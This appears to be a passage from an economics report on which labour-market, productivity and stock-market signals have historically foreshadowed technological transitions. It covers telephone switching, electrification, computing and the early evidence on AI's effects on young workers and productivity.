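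### Telephone operators

If a technology replaces workers, employment in their occupation should eventually fall. In *Answering the Call of Automation*, Feigenbaum and Gross (2020) studied American telephone operators, who connected calls by plugging wires into a switchboard. In 1920, operators made up about 2 percent of all working women and 4 percent of young, white, American-born working women. Mechanical switching let customers connect local calls themselves by turning a dial.

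Inventors developed mechanical telephone switching in the 1880s or early 1890s; Feigenbaum and Gross's papers differ on the date. AT&T, the dominant telephone company, began experimenting with it in 1902 but found that it cost more and performed worse than human operators. The company's engineers recommended it for large cities in 1917, and adoption began two years later. Dial service reached 32 percent of AT&T's telephones by 1930 and 60 percent by 1940, but the network was not fully mechanical until 1978.

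AT&T was slow to automate call switching partly because switching was tied to nearly every other part of its business, according to *Organizational and Economic Obstacles to Automation* (Feigenbaum and Gross, 2023). The company eventually automated mainly because its network was growing. Each new customer added more possible connections, which made manual switching increasingly expensive in large cities.

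That growth also hid the job losses. Census counts of telephone industry operators peaked at 180,000 in 1930, so the decline first appeared in the 1940 census, two decades after AT&T began replacing operators. Anyone tracking total employment in the occupation would have had no warning.

Feigenbaum and Gross measured the effect by using differences in when cities switched. They dated each city's switch from AT&T's records and thousands of newspaper articles, and compared 261 smaller cities that switched before the 1940 census with more than 2,500 that did not. Smaller cities usually moved all their customers to dial service at once, so the periods before and after the switch are clearly separated. Young women's employment had followed similar trends in both groups before the switch.

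After a city switched to dial telephone service, the number of young women working as operators fell by 50 to 80 percent, a loss of about 2 percent of all young women's jobs. Because up to 40 percent of operators left the job each year, the switch may have eliminated what would have been a first job for as many as 10 to 15 percent of women in the most affected cohorts.

Yet women who reached working age after the switch were no less likely to have a job. Operators' share of young women's employment fell by 1.5 percentage points, while secretarial work gained 0.5 points and restaurant work 0.8. If that lost share had spread across other occupations in proportion to each occupation's size, secretarial work would have gained only 0.2 points and restaurant work less than 0.1. Job advertisements for typists and waitresses also rose by about 20 percent, which suggests that employers wanted more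 of these workers.

The estimate for total employment is less conclusive on its own, because it is not quite precise enough to rule out, at the 10 percent significance level, that every lost operator job left one more woman out of work. Employment did fall in the cities that the Great Depression hit hardest.

Women who were already operators did worse. Ten years after the last census before the switch, they were 8 percentage points less likely to be operators than similar women in other cities, a drop of about a third. Those over 25 were about 7 points less likely to be working at all, and those still working were more likely to have moved to a lower-paying occupation.

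The most useful early signal was AT&T's planning. Preparing an exchange for dialling took two to three years. In the 1910s, engineers projected that large cities would need up to 70 to 80 percent fewer operators, and smaller cities later saw reductions close to that. But these job losses were a poor guide to productivity gains. AT&T estimated that dialling saved less than an hour and a half a year for each business telephone.

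Computing replaced workers more gradually. Esposito and Zhang show that clerical and administrative occupations lost employment share over several decades, so it is hard to say when this signal changed.

### New job titles

New technologies also create work. By 2018, about 60 percent of American jobs had titles unknown in 1940, according to a 2024 study by David Autor and colleagues that Esposito and Zhang cite. Among professionals the share was 74 percent. Autor's team found the new titles by comparing successive census lists.

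The 60 percent figure covers 78 years and combines the effects of technology with those of other causes, such as new regulations or tastes. Some new titles may also describe old jobs, so the figure doesn't show that new work replaced old work one for one. The share of employment in titles added during the previous decade is more useful as a signal. Esposito and Zhang calculate this share from Autor and colleagues' data and also quote estimates by the economist Jeffrey Lin.

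| Percent of employment in titles new that decade | 1980 | 1990 | 2000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autor and colleagues' data | – | 3.8 | 11.4 |
| Lin | 8.5 | 8.2 | 4.4 |

New work tripled during the 1990s in one series and fell by almost half in the other. Lin started from different lists, so the signal's direction depends on which lists a researcher compares. Changes to the lists can also produce a false signal. In Autor and colleagues' data, job titles added during the 1940s made up 26.7 percent of employment in 1950, partly because officials had reorganised the index.

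New job titles also enter official records late. People doing new work often start under a familiar title or in a catch-all category. If officials revise the list of occupations every ten years, a title that appears just after one revision has to wait almost a decade for the next. Founders and contractors may do the work for years before any employer reports it as a job. Other changes in work never produce a new title, as when a lawyer starts to spend the day checking AI drafts.

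Online professional profiles are much faster. Revelio Labs, a workforce data firm that Esposito and Zhang cite, finds that the number of people in AI-related roles has grown 19 percent since November 2022, compared with 3 percent for all other roles. But people write their own profiles, and some may add "AI" to their title without changing what they do.

### Jobs at new firms

New firms have no old equipment or habits to give up, so they may adopt a new technology sooner than established firms. If new firms add jobs while established firms cut them, that might be a sign of a transition.

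In their November 2026 paper, Esposito and Zhang look for this pattern in Census Bureau data on the age of firms. Both work at micro1, which recruits people to help train AI models, and Esposito is also at Northeastern University. Their employer has a commercial interest in the idea that AI creates work for people, although the historical data are public.

Between 1982 and 1998, firms in their first year added an average of 2.8 million jobs a year, while older firms lost about 1 million. By 1998, firms founded in 1978 or later employed 42 percent of workers. But new firms add jobs in any period, because a firm can't shed jobs before it has hired anyone. Without a comparison with decades that had no new technology, the totals are weak evidence about computing.

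Esposito and Zhang's comparison of industries is more informative. They measured how exposed 84 industries were to automation, using each industry's mix of occupations in 1980 and the automation patents of the 1980s. The table shows how employment differed in industries that were one standard deviation more exposed, as a percentage of the industry's total employment in 1978. Standard errors are in brackets.

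| | 1982 | 1998 |
|---|---|---|
| Firms operating before 1977 | −4.95 (1.84) | −9.39 (6.57) |
| Firms founded later | +0.82 (1.28) | +5.94 (7.17) |

By 1982, incumbents in more exposed industries had clearly fallen behind. The estimate for new firms is too imprecise to establish a later gain, since its 95 percent interval runs from a loss of about 8 points to a gain of 20. The evidence therefore supports the claim that automation hurt incumbents, but not the claim that new firms made up the loss.

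Even the 1982 result may not reflect the effect of computers, because the patents cover automation of all kinds and 1982 was a year of deep recession. When Esposito and Zhang instead ranked industries by how much routine mental work they involved, which is closer to what office computers replaced, the differences were small and imprecise.

The next table gives the lead times of these labour signals in years.

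| Signal | Arrival | Rise in productivity growth |
|---|---|---|
| Skill premium starts to rise (1978) | −7 | about 17 |
| Number of telephone operators starts to fall (1930) | −36 | −11 |
| Share of jobs in new titles has tripled (2000) | −29 | about −5 |
| Incumbents in exposed industries fall behind (1982) | −11 | about 13 |

None of these signals came before the technology arrived. Two came before the rise in productivity growth, both in the computing era. Only one of those two, the skill premium, could be observed at the time, because the other relies on Esposito and Zhang's exposure measure, which depends on patents from the whole of the 1980s.

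Esposito and Zhang find no clear effect of AI so far on employment at existing or new workplaces. Between late 2022 and early 2026, industries one standard deviation more exposed to language models lost 1.1 points more employment at existing workplaces, with a standard error of 1.9, and gained no more jobs than other industries at new ones. Business formation may be responding sooner than employment. Two 2026 studies that Esposito and Zhang cite find 10 to 20 percent more new firms in industries where AI helps most with starting a business, but many founders never hire anyone.

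This lack of effect is hard to interpret. In Esposito and Zhang's economic model, an AI improvement cuts paid hours by 4.6 percent if it arrives all at once. If its benefits spread over seven years, hours never fall by more than 0.23 percent, which is too little to detect in payroll data. Esposito and Zhang acknowledge that the data would look the same if AI had no effect on jobs.

In their model, slow record-keeping can also exaggerate job losses. If new work takes an average of one to three years to appear in the statistics, a real dip of 0.23 percent looks like one of 0.6 to 1.0 percent.

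### Young workers in jobs exposed to AI

The most discussed signal of AI in the labour market is weak employment among people starting their careers. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) uses records from ADP, a payroll company that also supports the Stanford lab behind the study. Its main sample covers 3.5 to 5 million full-time workers a month at a fixed set of firms from January 2021 to June 2026. It sorts occupations into five groups by how much of the work a language model could affect.

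Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment in the two most exposed groups fell by about 11 percent between November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and June 2026. In the other three groups it grew by about 10 percent. Employment in the exposed groups is therefore about 19 percent lower than it would be if it had grown at the same rate as in the others. Older workers show no comparable gap. Across all ages, employment in the most exposed group grew by about 4 percent, compared with 6 percent in the whole sample.

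The shortfall comes from firms hiring fewer young people, not from more of them leaving or losing their jobs. It is concentrated in occupations where people mostly use AI to automate tasks, and young workers' employment has not shown a similar decline where people mostly use it as an aid. In an earlier case, young women lost entry-level jobs in cities that automated their telephone exchanges, while the total number of operators was still rising.

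Comparing the paper's headline figures across versions overstates how quickly the gap has grown, because earlier versions, which reported declines of 13 and then 16 percent, used a different method. By the current method, the shortfall grew from 15 percent in July 2025 to 19 percent in June 2026. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *AI Economic Indicators* updates these series every month, so this signal is published with much less delay than any of the historical ones.

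Brynjolfsson and colleagues find only small differences in base pay between jobs that are more and less exposed to AI, although their data leave out bonuses and shares, which matter most in highly paid occupations. AI may also affect the skill premium differently from earlier technologies. If it is best at replacing knowledge that people learn from books and courses, as Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest, it could narrow the pay gap between graduates and other workers.

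Esposito and Zhang report that Revelio Labs repeated the analysis with American online profiles and also found a gap for the youngest workers, of 20 percent by August 2026. Revelio found a 7 percent gap for workers of all ages, whereas the payroll data show no comparable gap among experienced workers.

Revelio Labs also found that job postings in the most exposed occupations were 29 percent below those in the least exposed. A study of nearly all US postings from 2019 to March 2025 found that postings for routine roles fell by 13 percent after ChatGPT's release, while those for analytical, technical and creative roles rose by 20 percent. Postings appear before hires, but they are a noisy signal because firms fill some jobs without advertising, and AI makes it easier to advertise jobs they may never fill.

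By contrast, Humlum and Vestergaard found no effect of chatbot use on pay or hours in Denmark. For *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects*, they surveyed 25,000 workers at 7,000 workplaces in 11 exposed occupations in late 2023 and 2024. They linked the answers to official records and compared how pay and hours changed for people and workplaces that used chatbots and for those that did not. The current version of the study rules out changes larger than 2 percent after two years, including in early-career jobs.

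The studies may disagree partly because a comparison of workers who have jobs misses people whom firms never hired. But Humlum and Vestergaard also found no change in total hours at workplaces, which a large cut in hiring should have reduced. Danish firms may have responded differently, or the American decline may have other causes. Two years may also be too short for effects on pay and hours to appear. *Still Waters, Rapid Currents* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2026) reports that most employers in exposed occupations have introduced chatbots and that new AI-related tasks are widespread, so work is changing even though pay and hours are not.

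### AI, interest rates or past overhiring

Rising interest rates could instead explain the American decline. They began to rise in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT's release. Higher rates discourage hiring, which hurts young people most because more of them are looking for a first job. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) reply in *Canaries, Interest Rates, and Timing* that rates affect employment in general but do not explain well why entry-level hiring fell so much more.

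The payroll data mostly support the view that interest rates do not explain the weaker job growth among young workers in occupations exposed to AI. Occupations that are sensitive to interest rates, such as construction work, tend to be less exposed to AI. Among young workers, employment growth was 18 percentage points lower in the most exposed fifth of occupations than in the least exposed fifth, and adjusting for interest rates leaves this gap unchanged. But the measure of sensitivity dates from before 2020 and mainly reflects goods-producing industries, so it may miss some of the effect of interest rates on office jobs.

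Another explanation is that firms hired too many people during the pandemic and then cut back. Technology firms are the usual example, but Brynjolfsson and colleagues find a similar gap when they leave out those firms or all computer occupations. In their longer series, which starts in 2018, young workers' employment in the most exposed occupations had risen by about 13 points relative to the least exposed by mid-2020. That gain was gone by November 2022, and this relative measure has since fallen by about another 17 points.

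If firms were only correcting past overhiring, the decline should have stopped once employment returned to its earlier relative level. But it continued for more than three years, even after interest rates fell. Overhiring therefore explains the decline before ChatGPT much better than the decline since.

But the decline did not change much when ChatGPT came out. It averaged between 5 and 6 points a year from mid-2020 to late 2022, and a little under 5 points a year after that. Someone who treated a fall in this series as a sign of AI would have raised a false alarm in 2021 or 2022, before most firms had a chatbot to use.

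Education is harder to account for. When Brynjolfsson and colleagues control for the share of graduates in each occupation, the 18-point gap falls to 9 points. In the sample that starts in 2021, it falls from 19 points to 6 and is no longer statistically significant. Something other than AI, such as disrupted schooling during the pandemic, may have hurt young graduates. But AI may affect graduates the most because it can do the kind of work they trained for, in which case controlling for education removes part of AI's effect.

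Researchers also disagree about how much of the apparent link between AI and weak hiring of junior staff is due to remote work, which makes it harder to train new staff. Peter Lambert and Yannick Schindler find that remote work accounts for much of the link. Brynjolfsson and colleagues still find the link after allowing for remote work in their payroll data.

The size of the decline is also uncertain, because ADP's customers are not typical of the economy. Between 2022 and 2024, the gap between the most and least exposed young workers was 13 points in the payroll data but 2 points in the government's large American Community Survey, and the second figure could easily be zero. The two sources agree closely for professional, information and financial services, with gaps of 23 and 21 points. They differ most in education, health and public administration, where the survey shows exposed jobs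 growing faster. A change in how the Census Bureau weights the survey may explain some of the difference.

The evidence that entry-level office work has declined is therefore strong, but the evidence that AI caused most of the decline is weaker. Brynjolfsson and colleagues describe their results as early indicators rather than estimates of AI's effect. Comparing firms that adopt AI with firms that don't would be a more direct test, but firms choose whether to adopt it. Revelio Labs finds that adopters have been adding staff faster than other firms, which could mean that AI helps firms grow or that growing firms are more likely to buy it.

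## Productivity statistics

Electric motors and computers were on sale for decades before productivity growth rose. Firms had to reorganise work before they gained much from either technology, and statisticians needed several more years to measure some of the gains. Productivity statistics are therefore more useful for confirming a transition than for predicting one.

### From one steam engine to a motor on every machine

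Paul David attributes the delay in electricity's gains to how factories used power. *From Shafts to Wires* (Devine, 1983) describes the changes in detail. In a steam-powered factory, one engine turned metal shafts that hung from the ceiling and ran the length of each floor. Leather belts connected the shafts to the machines, which had to stand in rows parallel to them. All the shafts turned all day, even when few machines were in use, and one breakdown could stop a whole room.

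In the 1880s, some factory owners replaced the steam engine with an electric motor and kept the shafts and belts. A single large motor in a textile mill might drive more than 1,000 looms.

In the 1890s, factories began to use a separate motor and a short shaft for each group of machines, an arrangement called group drive. General Electric's plant in Schenectady, New York, had 43 motors in about 40 workshops. Owners could switch off idle groups, and they typically burned 20 to 25 percent less coal. But fuel made up only about 0.5 to 3 percent of production costs, so the saving reduced those costs by less than 1 percent.

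Unit drive put a motor on every machine. It needed five to seven times as much motor capacity as group drive, because each motor had to handle its own machine's heaviest load. But it removed the overhead shafts, so owners could arrange machines in the order of the work and lift materials with cranes. In 1901 the engineer F. B. Crocker reported that factories with electric drive often produced 20 to 30 percent more with the same space, machines and workers.

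Firms needed new buildings to get the full benefit of electric power. David and Wright describe single-storey factories laid out in a line, so that materials moved steadily from one machine to the next. These buildings were also cheaper because their walls no longer had to support heavy shafts. But few owners would abandon a working factory for these advantages, and many waited until the investment boom of the 1920s. Some engineers still defended group drive in 1926.

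The table shows annual growth in American manufacturing, calculated from figures by the economist John Kendrick that Devine reprints.

| Percent a year | 1889–99 | 1899–1909 | 1909–19 | 1919–29 | 1929–37 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output per hour | 1.4 | 1.3 | 1.1 | 5.6 | 2.0 |
| Output per unit of capital | −1.0 | −1.6 | −1.9 | 4.3 | 2.4 |

These figures showed no sign of the surge before 1919. Growth in output per hour was slowing slightly, and each unit of capital produced less every decade, partly because firms added motors to their old equipment instead of replacing it. Projecting the 1909–19 trend forward would have given a 12 percent rise in output per hour in the 1920s, but the actual rise was 72 percent.

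### Why the gains peak after the halfway point

Even without any reorganisation, a new technology adds little to average productivity while few firms use it. If a new method needs a fraction d less labour and capital for the same output, and a share s of output already comes from it, the method's contribution to total factor productivity growth is:

d × (yearly rise in s) ÷ (1 − d × s)

Suppose a new method saves 30 percent of the inputs needed per unit of output and spreads along a logistic curve. Its contribution to productivity growth peaks when it accounts for about 54 percent of output. At 5 percent of output, the contribution is only a sixth as large.

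David (2000), in *Understanding Digital Technology's Evolution and the Path of Measured Productivity Growth*, notes that electricity fits this pattern, since electric motors began to supply more than half of factory power at about the time the productivity surge began. He also warns that the match may be a coincidence and doesn't guarantee a similar surge from computers.

Electricity probably did not cause the whole surge. Total factor productivity in manufacturing rose by 76 percent in the 1920s. If electric drive raised output by 30 percent, the top of Crocker's usual range, it would explain less than half of that rise even if every factory had switched during the decade. Crocker made his estimate before most single-storey factories were built, so the true gain from electric drive may have been larger.

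David and Wright also credit changes in the labour market. War and then new laws ended mass immigration from Europe, and after 1920 industrial wages were 50 to 70 percent higher, relative to prices, than a decade earlier. Employers had more reason to save labour, choose workers carefully and keep them.

Productivity growth sped up in 13 of 14 groups of manufacturing industries. One would expect this from a general-purpose technology, but higher wages would also have affected every industry. Output per unit of capital tended to rise most in the industries that electrified most, which is better evidence for electricity's role.

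### The computer paradox

In 1987 the economist Robert Solow remarked, "You can see the computer age everywhere but in the productivity statistics." Economists came to call this the productivity paradox. David groups their explanations into three: the statistics might be missing the gains, enthusiasts might have oversold computers, or firms might need decades to reorganise around them, as they had with electricity.

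The statistics missed some gains. For example, computers let airlines take bookings by telephone at any hour, which helped customers but did not count as extra output.

A simpler answer, from growth accounting, is that computers were spreading quickly but were still too small a part of the economy to add much to growth. Growth accounting estimates an input's contribution by multiplying its growth rate by its share of total income. According to figures David cites from the economist Daniel Sichel, the stock of computer hardware grew by about 17 percent a year between 1987 and 1993 and earned 0.9 percent of income. Software grew by 15 percent a year and earned 0.7 percent. Together they added about 0.26 percentage points a year to output growth (17 × 0.009 + 15 × 0.007).

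The contribution of computers became large only in the late 1990s. In 2000, Federal Reserve economists Sichel and Stephen Oliner estimated that making and using information technology explained about two-thirds of the roughly one-percentage-point rise in annual labour productivity growth between the first and second halves of the 1990s. Their method assumes that computers earn a normal return, so it would miss any wider benefits and overstate the contribution of computers that firms bought but barely used.

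Computers also played too small a role before then to explain why growth first slowed. By David's figures, total factor productivity in the whole economy grew by about 1.4 percent a year from 1890 to 1966 but by only 0.04 percent a year from 1966 to 1989. Yet in 1979 computers still provided less than 1 percent of the services that businesses got from their equipment. Oil shocks and inflation are possible causes, although growth stayed weak after they passed.

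The slowdown in productivity growth after 1966 is only partly comparable to the slow growth while electricity was spreading. The earlier problem was mainly in manufacturing, whereas the later slowdown affected the whole economy and began before most firms had a computer. The delay in benefiting from computers may explain why growth did not recover sooner, but something else must have caused most of the fall.

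### The productivity J-curve

The dip in measured productivity while staff reorganise their work is only the first half of the J-curve proposed by Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson. Suppose 100 people each make one unit of goods a year. For one year, five of them stop making goods and redesign everyone's work around a new technology. Afterwards all 100 make goods again, each producing 10 percent more than before.

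| | Before | During the redesign | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| People making goods | 100 | 95 | 100 |
| People redesigning work | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| Goods produced | 100 | 95 | 110 |
| Measured output per worker | 1.00 | 0.95 | 1.10 |
| Output per worker, counting the redesign | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.10 |

Measured productivity falls by 5 percent and then jumps by 16 percent. If statisticians counted the redesign as output, valued at the goods lost to it, productivity would stay level and then rise by 10 percent. The official figures understate growth while firms are investing and overstate it when the investment raises output.

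The J-curve is a poor early signal, because measured productivity would also have fallen by 5 percent if the five people had wasted their year. An analyst can't tell whether the year was wasted until the gains arrive or fail to arrive.

The J-curve also cannot explain a long slowdown unless unmeasured investment keeps growing as a share of output. To account for the whole slowdown of 1966–89, unmeasured investment would have had to rise from zero to more than a quarter of output, which seems far too much for firms that were only beginning to use computers.

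### The missing productivity of 1996

In 1996, American unemployment was falling, and many officials at the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, worried that inflation would follow. By the second half of the year, a substantial minority of its interest-rate committee wanted to raise rates. Alan Greenspan, the chairman, persuaded the committee to hold them at 5.25 percent. He argued that information technology was raising productivity, so the economy could grow faster without pushing up prices.

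The official data showed the opposite. The St. Louis Fed's *Guiding Monetary Policy during a Productivity Boom* (2026) compares the first published figures with revised ones.

| Growth in output per hour over four quarters, percent | To third quarter of 1995 | To third quarter of 1996 |
|---|---|---|
| First published | 3.4 | 0.4 |
| Revised | 1.6 | 2.5 |

The first estimates of productivity growth were almost two percentage points too high for 1995 and about two points too low for 1996, so they showed growth falling sharply when it was speeding up.

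Greenspan had doubted the data for years. Transcripts quoted in *How Does the FOMC Learn About Economic Revolutions?* (Anderson and Kliesen, 2011) show that he told colleagues in December 1992 that new software might at last be making computers productive. He based this partly on a breakfast with manufacturing executives. In December 1995 he cited David's work on electricity and called the productivity data "lousy". He also complained that statisticians did not count in-house training as investment, which is close to the idea behind the J-curve. But he called his view a hypothesis and said it might take five to ten years to confirm.

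Greenspan could use profits to check productivity without relying on the output figures. If hourly pay rises by 4 percent, prices rise by 1 percent, and wages take the same share of firms' revenue, output per hour must have risen by about 3 percent. With a smaller rise, wages would have taken a larger share. In the mid-1990s pay was rising, inflation was steady and profits were strong. In May 1997, Greenspan used pay data to infer that productivity had grown by about 3 percent over the previous year.

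Some of the official figures for services were also hard to believe. Greenspan asked two Federal Reserve economists, Carol Corrado and Lawrence Slifman, to examine them by sector. *Fed Study Bolsters Greenspan's Optimistic Outlook on Economy* (Wessel 1996) reports that the official figures showed productivity falling by 1.5 percent a year in hotels and 1.8 percent a year in health services. They also showed it falling since 1973 across partnerships, small unincorporated firms and non-profits, which produced about a quarter of non-farm output, even though profits at these businesses had held up. Corrado and Slifman concluded that productivity in the whole economy might have grown half a percentage point a year faster than reported over the previous 20 years.

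Edwin Dean of the Bureau of Labor Statistics objected that the study combined data on production with separately collected data on income. Barry Bosworth of the Brookings Institution doubted that anyone could measure productivity reliably by sector. The total could be right even if the sector figures were wrong. If a manufacturer hires an outside firm to do its cleaning, for example, statisticians may credit too much of the gain to manufacturing and too little to services.

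The study also did not show whether growth had sped up, the question that mattered most for interest rates. If the statistics had missed half a point of growth every year for 20 years, growth was higher than reported but had not necessarily sped up. Corrado and Slifman took no position on this, according to Wessel.

### How revisions changed the record

The FRED Blog's *Productivity growth, as seen in 1996* (2026) compares estimates of average growth in output per hour between 1989 and 1995. The estimate was 0.89 percent a year in the data available in September 1996, 1.40 percent in the February 2000 data and 1.51 percent in the June 2026 data.

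Much of the first increase came from a 1999 change in the national accounts, which began to count software purchases as investment instead of a running cost. Suppose final output excluding software rises from 100 to 110 over several years, while firms' software purchases rise from 1 to 4. If software is a running cost, it is left out of final output, which grows by 10 percent. If software is an investment, final output rises from 101 to 114, or by about 13 percent. Hours worked are the same in both cases, so measured productivity growth is also higher when software counts as investment.

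This change supported Greenspan's view that the statistics were too low. But it also raised measured growth before 1996, so it was not by itself evidence that growth had sped up.

The revisions also removed part of the productivity paradox by showing that some of the slowdown economists were trying to explain had not happened. In early 2000, David was still using figures that showed productivity growth weakening further after 1988, to 0.83 percent a year. In the revised data, growth in 1989–95 was no slower than the 1.4 percent a year of the 1980s.

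### Skill or luck

Greenspan recognised the speed-up in productivity growth more than two years before his own staff did. They cut their estimate of trend productivity growth from 1.1 to 0.9 percent in February 1997, then raised it to 1.5 percent in May 1998 and 1.9 percent in March 1999. But the speed-up had begun by about 1995, so he recognised a change already under way rather than predicting one.

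*FOMC Learning and Productivity Growth (1985-2003)* (Anderson and Kliesen, 2010) shows that the same kinds of evidence had misled other officials in the 1980s. In 1983 and 1984, Chairman Paul Volcker and Boston Fed head Frank Morris thought the staff's estimate of 1 to 1.5 percent productivity growth was too low. They pointed to a boom in electronic equipment, and Morris cited firms that expected very high productivity from it. Another official mentioned rising profits, and in 1986 Governor Wayne Angell questioned the figures for services. Productivity grew by 1.4 percent a year over the decade, much as the staff had expected.

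Greenspan's first call also came too early. In March 1993 he told colleagues that the pickup in productivity was probably "basically real", but a lasting rise in growth did not begin for another two years. Company reports and doubts about the statistics thus led to a false alarm in the 1980s, a premature call in 1993 and a correct one in 1995–96.

Greenspan had better evidence by 1996. Unemployment kept falling without a rise in inflation, which suggested that the economy could produce more than the Federal Reserve's staff thought. But he also believed workers were accepting smaller pay rises because they feared losing their jobs to new technology. Cheap imports were holding down prices too. Low inflation would have made his decision look wise even if productivity growth had not sped up.

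The decision was also cautious. The Fed did not cut rates, and in March 1997 it raised them by a quarter of a percentage point. Greenspan deserves credit for checking doubtful statistics against profits and prices, and for explaining his reasoning in advance. But one success after two misses is weak evidence that he or anyone else using his methods could reliably spot a technological transition.

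### Productivity in 2026

American output per hour rose by 2.1 percent over the year to the third quarter of 2026, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*. That is faster than the average of 1.4 percent a year between 1973 and 1995, but slower than the revised figure for 1996, which was reached without AI.

The quarterly figures are much noisier. Newsroom America's *US Productivity Rises 3.6% in Third Quarter of 2026* (2026) reports that productivity grew at an annualised rate of 3.6 percent in the third quarter, up from 1.4 percent in the second. In manufacturing, productivity growth slowed from 1.9 to 0.3 percent over the same two quarters.

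Labour costs per unit of output fell at an annual rate of 0.7 percent in the third quarter, after rising by 1.3 percent in the second. The figures imply that hourly pay grew by a little under 3 percent in both quarters, so the fall in unit costs came almost entirely from the higher productivity estimate and adds little separate evidence of a productivity gain.

AI has probably contributed too little so far to stand out in productivity statistics. In the quarterly survey of workers, the share of work hours that AI saves rose by 0.6 percentage points in just under two years. Even if firms had turned all of that time into extra output, it would have raised annual productivity growth by only about a third of a percentage point.

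Suppose annual growth typically varies by one percentage point around its trend for reasons unrelated to AI. An analyst would need about four years of data to detect a lasting rise of one point with reasonable confidence, and about 16 years to detect a rise of half a point. A rise of three points would be visible within a year, so these statistics could confirm a very large effect of AI fairly quickly, but not a modest one.

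This calculation assumes the data are accurate. An error as large as the one in 1996 would put the true figure for the latest year between about 0 and 4 percent. Total factor productivity figures, which would help separate the effect of AI from that of heavy investment in data centres, take longer to appear. The Bureau of Labor Statistics released the 2025 results in November 2026, in its *Total Factor Productivity for Major Industries News Release*.

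The St. Louis Fed says AI's effect on productivity across the economy is still unclear, but reports that productivity appears to have risen in occupations where AI use has grown. It also notes that executives increasingly tell investors they expect large gains from AI. Such company reports helped Greenspan in 1996, but similar ones had misled his predecessors in the 1980s. If firms are now spending more time reorganising work around AI, the J-curve implies that official figures understate current growth, but nobody yet knows how much of that effort will raise productivity.

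## Stock prices and interest rates

Share and bond prices change every trading day, and nobody revises them later. They also depend on what investors expect, so they could in principle move years before a new technology raises productivity. But it is hard to tell which expectation moved them.

### The fall of 1973–74

*The IT Revolution and the Stock Market* (Greenwood and Jovanovic, 1999) proposes that investors foresaw computing long before it raised productivity growth. In this account, American share prices fell because older technologies had lost momentum or would give way to computers. The firms that would profit from computers added to the market's value only in the 1980s.

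*Technology and the Stock Market* (Jovanovic, 2000) reports that the total value of American shares fell from 113 percent of GDP in 1968 to 45 percent in 1974 and stayed near that level for ten years. By 1996 it had risen to 132 percent, but companies already trading in 1968 accounted for less than a fifth of the rise after 1981. The rest came from companies listed later, such as Microsoft, which went public in 1986.

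Share prices can fall long before profits do. Suppose a firm earns $10 million a year and investors discount future profits at 5 percent a year. If they expect the profits to last forever, the firm is worth $200 million. If they learn that a new technology will end the profits after 15 years, it is worth only $104 million, although its current business hasn't changed. *The Information-Technology Revolution and the Stock Market* (Hobijn and Jovanovic, 2001) uses a model of this kind, in which new equipment makes old equipment worthless only after a delay.

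An earlier version of *The Information Technology Revolution and the Stock Market* (Hobijn and Jovanovic, 2000) assumes that investors anticipated the change by early 1973, that established firms resisted computers and lost value as a result, and that the threat of a takeover was too weak to make many of them modernise until the mid-1980s.

If computing caused the fall, shares should have dropped most in the sectors that later used computers most. Jovanovic reports that they did, and that service companies performed worse than many manufacturers. Jovanovic and Rousseau find the same pattern among 2,218 firms between 1971 and 1975.

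Between 1971 and 1975, the oldest firms in those sectors lost less than younger firms. Under the hypothesis, they should have lost the most, because they would have found it hardest to change. They did lose the most when the comparison runs to 1990 or 1995, but not before. Small companies also lost ground to large ones until 1974, although the hypothesis implies that they should have gained. Investors may have had some idea which sectors computers would disrupt, but they did not identify the firms that would suffer most.

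The main rival explanation is the oil shock of 1973. Jovanovic rejects it because oil was a small part of most firms' costs and shares in oil-intensive sectors fell no more than others. An oil shock should also have hurt current earnings more than future ones, so share values should have risen relative to output. These are good arguments against a direct effect of oil prices on costs, but they are weaker against indirect effects, since inflation and recession could have made investors demand higher returns from all shares.

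The 1999 and 2000 papers also differ on when investors supposedly learned about computing. The first explains a decline that began in the late 1960s, before the microprocessor existed, while the second says that investors anticipated the change by early 1973.

Electricity is a further problem, because share prices did not fall in the same way when it arrived. Jovanovic and Rousseau suggest that the stock market of the early 1890s was too small and too dominated by railways to reflect the change, or that investors recognised electricity's potential only gradually. Either could be true, but such explanations make the hypothesis hard to test, because the absence of a fall in share prices then does not count against it.

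### New listings

Investors can also watch the value of newly listed companies as a share of the whole stock market. Jovanovic and Rousseau found that this share surged between 1895 and 1929 and again after 1977. The first surge began a year after electricity arrived and the second six years after computing did, but both began about two decades before productivity growth rose.

Listings are public, so people at the time could have counted them. But companies prefer to sell shares when prices are high, so a wave of listings may show only that the market is rising. The first wave also lasted 34 years, which is too long to help date the gains from electricity.

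There is little evidence that stock listings showed which sectors would adopt a technology. If new companies brought the technology in, sectors with more listings should have adopted it more fully. Jovanovic and Rousseau compared listings in 15 manufacturing sectors between 1890 and 1930 with each sector's use of electric power in 1929. The relationship was positive, but listings explained only 3 percent of the variation between sectors (R-squared = 0.03). For computing, listings explained 1 percent. Neither result was statistically significant.

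Listings were a better guide to which companies would last. Jovanovic finds that companies that listed in the 1920s were worth almost $1.5 trillion in 1998, far more than companies that listed in any other decade before the 1960s, despite the crash of 1929. In June 2000, three months after internet shares peaked, Jovanovic predicted that the surviving internet companies would more than make up for the failures. Many internet companies soon collapsed, but Amazon, which listed in 1997, became one of the most valuable companies in the world.

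### How a boom and bust can be rational

*Technological Revolutions and Stock Prices* (Pástor and Veronesi, 2009) uses a model to show that a pattern similar to a boom in technology shares can arise even if investors make no mistakes. Economists often attribute such booms to irrational enthusiasm.

1. A new technology appears, and nobody knows whether it would make the economy more or less productive. A few new firms try it on a small scale, and investors learn from the results.
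2. Uncertainty makes these firms more valuable, because growth compounds. Suppose a firm's profits will grow for ten years at either 0 or 20 percent a year, with equal probability. On average, they will reach 3.6 times their current level. If growth of 10 percent a year were certain, they would reach only 2.6 times. Investors do not demand a higher return for this risk, because the firms are too small to affect their total wealth.
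3. If the early results are good, investors expect higher profits and the new firms' shares rise. It also becomes more likely that the rest of the economy will adopt the technology.
4. As wide adoption approaches, everyone's wealth starts to depend on how well the technology works. Investors can no longer avoid the risk by holding other shares, so they demand a higher return, which means paying less for shares today. Prices fall throughout the market, and the new firms' shares fall most.
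5. Once the expected gain is large enough, established firms adopt the technology and productivity begins to rise.

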